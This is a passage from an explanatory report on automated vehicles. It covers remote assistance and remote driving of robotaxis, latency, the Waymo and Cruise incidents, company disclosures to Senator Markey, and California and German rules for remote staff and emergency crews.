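Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reports the Volkswagen plan, and Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports the General Motors plan. Changan also plans mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Changan's Zhang Xiaoyu* (2026). Some Chinese cars already carry hardware for Level 3, but having the hardware does not give the owner permission to look away. IT之家's *问界汽车面向 L3 的研发和测试体系公开，实车测试里程达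 1100 万公里* (2026) reports that AITO fits what it calls an "L3 architecture" to every version of its latest M9 and M8.

In early December 2026, private buyers in Europe, the United States and China therefore have few or no new Level 3 cars to choose from, although Mercedes and BMW models sold earlier remain on the road. The two companies withdrew their systems mostly for commercial reasons, and none of these reports says that either did so because users failed to take over in time.

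The replacement for Level 3 relies more on human supervision. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that Mercedes came to "regret", in its own word, rushing into Level 3. The company's new Level 2 system for US motorways lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), more than twice the US speed limit for Drive Pilot. At 85 mph, the car covers 38 m every second, and the driver has to notice a mistake without being prompted by a transition demand.

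## What can remote staff do for a car without a driver?

When a driverless taxi's automated driving system (ADS) cannot determine with enough confidence what to do, it can contact a person in an operations centre. In most services, that person only gives advice and the ADS keeps driving. In at least one, staff can also drive the car remotely, though only at walking or jogging pace.

### Who closes the control loop?

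In remote assistance, the control loop stays inside the car, where the ADS uses the effect of each movement to guide the next. The assistant's advice is one more input. In remote driving, the loop runs over the data link. Camera images travel to a distant station, a person reacts to them, and steering and braking commands travel back. A delay may make an assistant's advice out of date, but it leaves a remote driver steering by old images.

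In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about this work. Their replies, in letters to Markey (2026), describe what remote staff may do. May Mobility's assistants suggest or approve choices that may take a car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Remote assistance thus brings back human approval in the moment for cases that the limits set in advance don't cover. May Mobility says its staff have no access to the steering, brakes or speed.

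Tesla lets its remote staff do more. They can change a car's path, nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards, and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it. The car must be stopped or nearly stopped when they take control, and the software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that falls between advice and control. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to roll forward at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

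### One request, step by step

Suppose a delivery van blocks most of a narrow street and a worker beside it is waving. The companies' letters describe slightly different procedures, but a request goes roughly like this:

1. The ADS detects a situation it cannot interpret with confidence. A Motional car typically stops or slows to a very low speed before asking. A Waymo car may ask while moving, even if it could proceed without an answer.
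2. The car sends images and a question, sometimes with a proposed plan. Zoox's staff can also see what the car intends to do and hear what its microphones pick up.
3. Software passes the request to a free assistant. Waymo matches it with someone certified for that type of question.
4. The ADS keeps control and continues to work on the problem. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.
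5. The assistant answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
6. The ADS checks the answer against its current view of the road and its own limits. It can follow the advice, delay it or reject it.
7. The assistant moves on to the next request, and the system keeps a record.

In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The check in step 6 works well for this kind of mistake because the car's sensors can contradict the advice. The check is weaker when the assistant has to interpret what something means. If the assistant decides that the worker's wave means "come through", the car can confirm that the gap is empty but not that the assistant understood the wave correctly.

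In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions helped a car get past an unusual stationary obstacle. Better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres have since reduced that share to about 6%. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether Motional's cars now need less help overall.

### What does the delay allow?

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 m each second. The table shows how far it travels at that speed during the one-way delays listed in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Companies reported these delays themselves, in their letters or in later correspondence with Markey's staff. Some are averages and others are worst cases.

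| Company and link | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m |
| Waymo, US centres, median | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres, median | 250 ms | 3.5 m |
| Motional, car to operator | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.9 m |

A remote driver would have to wait for signals to travel in both directions. If Waymo's US delay were the same each way, the round trip would take 300 ms. With a slow human reaction of 1.5 s, a car braking firmly from 50 km/h takes 35 m to stop. The delay would increase this to 39 m, or to about 42 m over the Philippine link. Markey's office cites research suggesting that even a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous.

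Driving slowly makes the same delay easier to manage. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 m in 300 ms. That is reasonable for moving a stranded car out of a junction, but the delay would be too long for driving in normal traffic at higher speeds.

The communication link causes little of the delay in remote assistance. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, mostly because a person has to look at the scene and respond. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 m in 5 seconds, so a remote assistant cannot prevent an imminent collision, and the ADS has to brake or steer by itself.

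A car that needed remote guidance to avoid a crash would be unsafe even with a perfect link, because people answer too slowly. The extra 100 ms it takes Waymo to reach assistants in the Philippines matters little compared with the seconds they need to respond, although it would matter a great deal if they drove the cars. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation, but it also acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

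A remote assistant working from an outdated image can still give a wrong answer. If the assistant approves a path and a pedestrian then steps into it, the approval was correct only for the earlier image. The companies rely on the car's own check to catch such errors.

### What happens when the link drops?

All the companies that explain what happens when the connection is lost say their vehicles can stay safe without it. Motional's cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, or stay where they are if they have already stopped safely. Aurora's trucks would, for example, pull off the freeway if no assistant responded. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over.

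A remotely driven car has a harder problem, because it loses its driver along with the connection. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h, takes half a second to detect the loss and then brakes at 4 m/s²:

distance = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 4) ≈ 31 m

At 10 mph the same sequence takes less than 5 m. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, the "free corridor" method, in which the remote driver always keeps enough clear road ahead for such a stop. Another proposal is to plan routes through areas with good network coverage and lower the car's speed when the connection gets worse.

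These methods reduce the danger ahead but don't prevent a following vehicle from hitting the car when it brakes. Better network equipment can't remove the problem either. A car can use two mobile networks, but its maker doesn't control the masts or how many people use them.

BSI Flex 1886, which the British Standards Institution published in 2023, calls for enough automation on board to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link to remote staff fails. It warns that stopping in a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations. A companion document from 2025, BSI Flex 1887, covers the people who operate vehicles remotely and the organisations that employ them.

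### Why the permitted area should depend on the car

Developers usually decide where remote driving is acceptable by measuring the network. Under Brettin and colleagues' rule, the car must always be able to bring itself to an acceptable stop, so the decision would depend on what the car can do without a network. The conditions in which the car can meet this rule form an operational design domain for remote operation, which can be wider than that of the automated driving system.

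One of their examples is a motorway with an 80 km/h limit. The ADS can drive there only in dry weather, but the car also has a system that can stop it safely in rain. No system on board can handle snow.

| Weather | Can the ADS drive? | Can the car stop itself safely? | Is remote operation allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snow | No | No | No |

If it starts to rain, a remote operator can continue the trip because the car can stop by itself if the connection fails, although this delays the passengers. In snow, a lost connection would leave the car without a driver or a reliable way to stop, so the trip should not continue remotely even if the connection is excellent. An authority might therefore permit the service in summer but not in winter.

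The proposal weakens a common argument for remote operation, that people can take over when the software cannot handle a situation. It also requires a system that can stop safely in roadworks, which means interpreting at least some of what made them too difficult for the ADS. Brettin and colleagues accept that such a system would itself count as Level 4, since no driver is there to take over from it. But they argue that stopping safely is a narrower task than completing the journey, so engineers may find the system easier to build and test.

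The four researchers present the idea as a concept and have not tested it on a road. One of them also works for Vay, a Berlin company that develops remotely driven cars. Vay would benefit commercially from looser limits, so his support for this one is more credible.

### What did the companies tell Congress?

Markey's questions covered staff numbers, locations, delays, training and whether staff could drive. The companies answered between 17 February and 26 March 2026.

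| Company | Where remote staff work | Staff numbers | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | "Relatively small" | No |
| Motional | Nevada | Not given | No |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About 70 on duty at any time | No, but some can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
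| Zoox | United States | Not given | No |

Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles at the time, or roughly 43 for each assistant on duty. That figure does not measure an assistant's workload, because assistants work from a shared queue instead of watching particular cars, and not every car is on the road at once. Waymo keeps its actual ratio of operators to vehicles confidential.

Half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and no other company in the group uses staff abroad. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties raised concerns about this. These staff need a licence recognised in the Philippines, not a US one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and leaves complex incidents to a US team, whose work includes responding to collisions and arranging towing, according to Axios' *Senator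 calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

A US licence shows that someone once passed a test on American traffic law, which matters more for questions about signs or school buses than for checking whether a passenger has left rubbish on the seat. Waymo certifies staff for each type of request, which could deal with this difference, but in its letter the company does not explain which questions the Philippine staff may answer, except to rule out the most complex ones.

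Working hours also vary. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, while those at May Mobility work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The experiments on drivers show that people lose concentration when little happens, and a remote assistant may go from waiting to making a difficult decision within seconds. Neither company offered data on whether mistakes become more common late in a shift.

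Waymo cited a 2025 audit of its programme by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The audit included a visit of several days to one of the centres. It can show that Waymo trains staff as it claims, but not how often they give wrong answers.

### What did they withhold?

Markey asked the seven companies how often their vehicles request help and what proportion of sessions changed a vehicle's driving plan. None of them disclosed either figure.

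Waymo and May Mobility declined to describe crashes or near misses to which remote assistance contributed and withheld their internal operating policies, calling this information confidential. Aurora answered the question about crashes by repeating that its assistants do not operate the truck. Motional said remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay.

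The companies' best argument is that a raw count of requests would be misleading. If a car sends a request as a precaution and resolves the problem itself a second later, counting that request as human help exaggerates how much the car depends on remote staff. May Mobility adds that companies don't all measure requests the same way.

More detailed figures could address both objections. Companies could report how many requests their cars make per 1,000 miles, how many of those a person answers, how many answers change the car's plan, and how often the car has to stop because no answer arrives. A regulator could set the definitions. Axios reports that Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the industry's remote assistance.

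### Rules for remote staff in Germany, Switzerland and California

In both Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator reviews the manoeuvres that the ADS proposes for moving off after a stop. According to Kröger and Brettin, the operator can accept a manoeuvre or choose among several. In Germany, the operator, called the "Technische Aufsicht" (technical supervisor), can also suggest an alternative, but the car can carry it out only if the ADS accepts it.

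This is a stronger form of approval than answering a factual question, because the supervisor can see what the car will do next. It is also harder, because the supervisor has to understand the fault, the surroundings and the condition of the passengers, possibly while looking after several vehicles. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, especially when a sudden emergency follows a long quiet period, but they expect errors to decrease with experience.

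The German Road Traffic Act requires a self-driving car to put itself into a minimal risk condition when it reaches the limits of its permitted operating area. Brettin and colleagues point out that this seems to require a stop, so it is unclear when a remote operator may guide the car onwards instead.

Since July 2025, Germany has had separate rules for remotely driven vehicles. They limit a vehicle's operation by location, network coverage, weather, time and traffic. The vehicle must have a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the rules do not specify the function's design. The rules partly match Brettin and colleagues' proposal, but network coverage is still one of the limits on operation.

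The rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 focus on staff, setting licensing, permit and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in others. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised. These reports can reveal cases in which remote help failed or came too late, but they do not show how often requested help arrived in time.

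There are no equivalent federal standards in the United States, according to Markey's office.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Fortune (2025) reports that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. The power failure also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

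Some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross at dark traffic lights, and a backlog built up. The streets were already so congested that police had to direct traffic by hand, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

A small calculation shows how suddenly such a queue can form. Suppose 70 assistants each need 20 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 210 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once every 5 minutes, the staff receive 200 requests a minute and can just keep up. If each car instead reaches a dark signal and asks after every 2 minutes of driving, the average wait, w, settles where:

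1,000 / (2 + w) = 210

This gives a wait of about 2.8 minutes for each request. The number of cars is roughly right for San Francisco, and 70 is the number of assistants Waymo later reported worldwide, but the other values are invented. Real staff would also have had to help cars in other cities. The example shows why a ratio of staff to vehicles that works on an ordinary day can fail during a power cut, when many cars request help at once.

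Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately, because an assistant could tell one car to proceed while the car ahead of it was still waiting for help.

Waymo suspended its service that evening. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that most passengers had finished their trips before the cars returned or pulled over.

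Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure". This fits Waymo's explanation, although the software was designed to have cars request confirmation at a signal they could handle.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts, which deals with dark traffic lights but not with every citywide emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the mobile network and block roads at the same time, so neither more remote staff nor better information about power cuts would be enough.

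### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction in clear weather and was the first vehicle to stop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what followed in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). After three vehicles passed the bus from behind, the Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, as did the car behind, and nobody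 crashed.

The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant gave that answer. Markey's office suggests that the assistant may have lacked a US licence or received outdated images. Neither can be ruled out, but the assistant worked in Michigan, not at one of the Philippine centres, and an ordinary delay of a fraction of a second would not explain missing a signal that had already been on for some time. The assistant may also have misread a poor image, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly.

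The case exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that their cars reject unsafe advice. The ADS could detect that its lane was clear, so the advice presented no obvious risk of collision. The advice was wrong because of what the bus's signals meant. The car had been unable to determine that by itself, so it had little independent basis for rejecting the advice.

A car could require stronger evidence before acting on the more dangerous of two possible answers. Waiting behind a bus whose signals are off wastes a few seconds, but passing one whose signals are on can kill a child. If passing wrongly is 1,000 times as bad as waiting wrongly, the car should go only if the chance that the signals are on is below about 0.1%. If both answers are equally likely at first and assistants are right 99% of the time, a single "No" reduces that chance only to 1%, so the car should keep waiting.

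A second "No" from someone who judged the scene independently would reduce it to about 0.01%, which is low enough. These values are invented, and two people looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake. Still, the calculation shows why an answer from someone who is usually right may not be enough for a car to act on.

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles over similar violations. In this incident, however, the car stopped correctly, then left because of the answer it received.

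### Does remote help undermine the claim of autonomy?

Markey's office argues that cars that often need human guidance are not as autonomous as their makers claim. In his letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) says the companies' silence about how often their cars need this guidance raises questions about the vehicles' "true level of autonomy". The companies reply that the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving and that remote assistants only supply information.

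The companies have the better case on the narrow question of who drives. SAE International's definition of Level 4 allows remote assistance if the car can reach a minimal risk condition without it. Waymo's staffing figures also make secret remote driving implausible. With 70 assistants on duty at all times, Waymo has 11,760 hours of their work a week. In February 2026, its cars were covering more than 4 million miles and 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if the assistants never paused, they could spend at most about 11 seconds on each mile, or less than two minutes on each trip. At an average of 20 mph, a mile takes 3 minutes, so they could be involved for no more than about 6% of the driving time.

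The same arithmetic gives little information about how often cars need help, because it fits an 11-second request every mile as well as one long request every 50 miles. It also relies on Waymo's own numbers and cannot be applied to companies that did not disclose how many people they employ. Tesla's position is weaker because its staff can take direct control, even if only at low speed.

A car that can drive itself may still need human help to run as a taxi service. In San Francisco, the cars could stop without help, but some could not keep traffic moving. Markey's office argues that if a car has to pull over whenever it cannot reach a remote assistant, its operator evidently considers the assistant important. The dependence seems to vary. Motional says it brings its cars to a safe state as a precaution when they lose the connection, while Waymo's cars may keep driving as they look for a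 place to stop.

In the Austin case, the assistant spent only a moment on the request and never touched the controls, yet the assistant's answer determined whether the car passed the bus. Measuring autonomy by minutes of human involvement would make this case look trivial. A fair measure would have to include how much depended on each answer and what the car would have done without it, but the companies have published neither.

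## What happens after a crash or when emergency crews need the car to stop?

A driver who hits someone has to stop, help the injured and report the crash. When a driverless car hits someone, its software has to stop the car, and people far away have to arrange help and report the crash, often before any employee reaches the scene.

### What should happen after an impact?

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, draws lessons from a crash in San Francisco in 2023. Together with California's current rules, his recommendations imply roughly this sequence:

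1. The automated driving system (ADS) detects the impact and estimates what the car hit and where.
2. The car stops.
3. It stays still until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone underneath it.
4. Its hazard lights warn other traffic, to protect the people involved.
5. Remote staff look through the cameras and open a voice link to the people at the scene.
6. They call the emergency services if anyone might be hurt.
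7. The company keeps the video, the logs, a record of the software version and its staff's messages.

The third step conflicts with the usual aim of getting a stopped car out of traffic. After a collision, moving can be far more dangerous than blocking the lane.

### Why is a light impact hard to recognise?

A person weighs so much less than a car that hitting one barely changes the car's speed. If a car of mass M travelling at speed v hits a person of mass m and they move on together, the car loses:

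Δv = m·v/(M + m)

An 1,800 kg car that hits a 70 kg adult at 30 km/h loses about 0.3 m/s of speed from the impact. If it hits a 30 kg child at 10 km/h, it loses less than 0.05 m/s. Firm braking at 7 m/s² slows a car by 0.05 m/s in 7 ms, so the impact can be hard to distinguish from the braking. Potholes and kerbs also jolt a car, and a sensitive detector would stop it for many of them. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce these false stops but could cause it to miss a child.

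Cruise, then the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, used a system that detected collisions and then estimated how serious each one was. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) published with a law firm's report, describes the method. The system considered whether the object was a large vehicle or something smaller, and whether it had struck the front, rear or side of the car. It treated every smaller object as a possible person, even if the software could not identify it.

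The system worked out the location of the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. That position is least reliable when the car most needs it, because the car's body blocks the sensors' view of the ground beside and beneath the car.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Koopman combines the published investigations into a timeline, which the table shortens:

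| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.9 s before | The pedestrian steps into the Cruise car's lane; the car is accelerating through about 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 s before | She leaves its lane; the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 s before | She stops in the next lane because of oncoming traffic |
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
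| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and then runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | It stops |
| 1.83 s after | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s after | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 8.8 s after | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

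The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute, and its cameras recorded the Nissan hitting her. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own. After the Nissan hit her, the software identified and tracked her only intermittently. The car finally braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

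Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided the collision. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to appear there had no time left for processing. A car that had braked as a precaution when the Nissan hit her would have had about 2 seconds to spare. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, and the public version of the report leaves out much of the underlying analysis.

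Koopman also criticises what the car did even earlier. It sped up by 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because the software predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them.

### Why did the car pull over with a person underneath?

Just before contact, the car's lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The collision system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact of this kind, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

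The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over.

A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped again only because its wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds, which it treated as a fault in the vehicle. Without that stop, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). Exponent found no broken sensor, computer or actuator that could have contributed to the crash.

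The general rule of moving out of traffic after a minor side collision was reasonable, because it protects the passengers and everyone behind. The design fault was to let the ADS apply the rule using its own interpretation of the collision, which was likely to be unreliable, when a mistake could be disastrous. Treating every unidentified object as a possible person did not help, because the software had the wrong location.

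Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote staff before it moves after a crash. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. They knew enough to stop the manoeuvre, but the car had begun it before they connected. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends the same and adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car while it was still developing the technology.

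However, a waiting car blocks the road. On a street with 600 vehicles an hour in each lane, a 30-second wait would delay about five of them. That delay is minor compared with a possible injury, but the wait could be much longer if staff were busy or the data link failed. San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained about stationary robotaxis, and Koopman suggests that these complaints may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly. A stationary car is also in more danger on a motorway, so the same waiting time may not suit every road.

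Remote staff also had a duty to call the emergency services, regardless of what the car's software did. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did so. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's voice link to ask remote staff to keep the car still.

### What did Cruise and the regulators do?

Cruise first classed the event as a minor collision. Its managers focused on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact, and they showed journalists a video that left out the dragging. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging.

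That day, Cruise's representatives met federal, state and city officials. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event and waited for questions. Connection problems probably interrupted the video in three meetings, and in those meetings nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found no proof that the company intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible.

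Cruise's written reports also failed to mention that the car had moved again. In 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required companies to report certain crashes within a day and to follow up later. According to NHTSA, Cruise sent it the full video before filing the one-day report, but left the movement out of both that report and a second one on 11 October.

The consequences came quickly:

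- On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits.
- On 26 October, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*.
- In November, it recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that all of them had the defect.
- Its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports.
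- In September 2024, it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, an Associated Press article.

Cruise never regained its California permit to drive without a person on board, and its robotaxi service did not return. Koopman argues that failing to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was probably the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

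Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports that Cruise estimated its cars could have had a similar crash, with a risk of severe injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles without the software update. This was rare for a company that had driven just over 5 million miles. In a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's did in 2026, the same fault would cause between 2 and 20 such crashes a year. A larger fleet therefore needs better rules for rare events, even if each car drives just as safely.

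### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

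Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed.

| | San Francisco, 2023 | Santa Monica, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | 19.1 mph | 17 mph |
| Speed at impact | 18.6 mph | Under 6 mph, according to Waymo |
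| Conduct after stopping | Moved off after 0.05 s without human approval | Stayed in its lane until a remote assistant gave it directions to the kerb |
| Who called 911 | A bystander | The remote assistant |
| Injuries | Severe | Minor |

The Waymo then waited at the kerb for the police. Its response matches most of Koopman's advice, but the case was easier. The child was standing in daylight, so nobody had to work out whether she was under the car. The good outcome does not show how a Waymo would respond to a person trapped beneath it.

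### Would a human driver have done better?

Waymo says its system reacted faster than a human would have, Carscoops reports. This is plausible. A car braking at 7 m/s² takes about 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A driver at the same speed who started braking half a second later would have covered that distance before slowing at all, and would have hit her at 17 mph.

The comparison assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A car that brakes at a over a distance d loses 2ad from the square of its speed. Using Waymo's figures:

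2ad = 17² − 6² = 253

If the car had been travelling at √253, or about 15.9 mph, or slower, and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. At 15 mph, the car would probably not have touched her. This calculation relies on Waymo's unconfirmed impact speed and ignores how far she would have run in the extra time.

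NHTSA is investigating the car's speed. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, and how it responded after the impact. Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Drivers can expect children to do this outside a school, so where she crossed does not settle whether 17 mph was too fast.

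The early accounts differ on one detail. NHTSA's opening summary describes a child running from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign, based on video from the school and the car. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

### How can emergency crews control the car?

A firefighter reaching under a driverless car must be sure that it won't move. Police may need it to move at once because it is blocking an ambulance. California's rules give crews a voice link and access to any manual override system, so that they can keep the car still or get it moved.

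According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must give emergency crews instructions that explain how to approach the car, tell whether it is in automated mode, disconnect its power and move it out of the way. If the car has an override system, the instructions must also explain how to immobilise the car. If it has a steering wheel and pedals, an officer may then be able to drive it away. Otherwise, the crew depends on remote staff or a tow truck.

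Since 1 July 2026, companies must also run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Remote staff must answer both this line and the car's voice link within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, bring it to a controlled stop and follow the officials' instructions.

San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 shows why the state set a time limit for answering emergency crews' calls. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The new limit covers only the time to answer, so a company could meet it and still take much longer to move the car.

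### Clearing a whole area

Emergency officials can also send companies an electronic message that closes an area to driverless vehicles, for example around a fire. No more may enter, and those already inside must leave. The California DMV requires companies to direct their fleets out within two minutes of receiving the message. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 1 km in that time, but one stuck behind fire engines may not be able to leave.

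This order works even if a car does not recognise the emergency, so it would help with a hazard that the software cannot detect, such as a gas leak. But someone has to define and send the zone first, which is too slow for a sudden or moving operation, such as the traffic break that a Waymo tried to pass in November 2026. The company also has to reach its cars, which may be difficult if a disaster has damaged the mobile network.

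### What can a passenger do without pedals?

A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot brake or steer but can ask the car to stop. The ADS may delay the stop while it looks for a suitable place. This delay protects a passenger who asks to stop in a motorway lane, but it is a problem if the car is driving into danger it has not recognised.

The passenger can also talk to remote staff over a two-way link, which California has required in driverless test vehicles since 2018. Under the 2026 rules, a remote assistant's role can include alerting the ADS that it needs to stop, so a passenger who sees a flooded road that the car's sensors missed can warn the assistant. However, the 30-second limit on answering applies to emergency officials, and the California Assembly lists no equivalent for passengers. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 400 m in 30 seconds.

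After a crash, a passenger can call the emergency services directly and tell remote staff what the cameras may not show. Leaving the car is safe only if other traffic has stopped or the door opens away from it.

### Which data does the company keep, and who receives them?

The Cruise investigation shows how much a car can record. Exponent used video from nine cameras, the tracked positions of other road users, and the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and wheel speeds. It relied on Cruise for this material.

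Cruise also controlled when others saw the footage. Remote staff received a 3-second clip within seconds and a 14-second clip after about three minutes, and neither showed the dragging. That night, police let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the 14-second clip. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees received no notice until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the car's data finished uploading.

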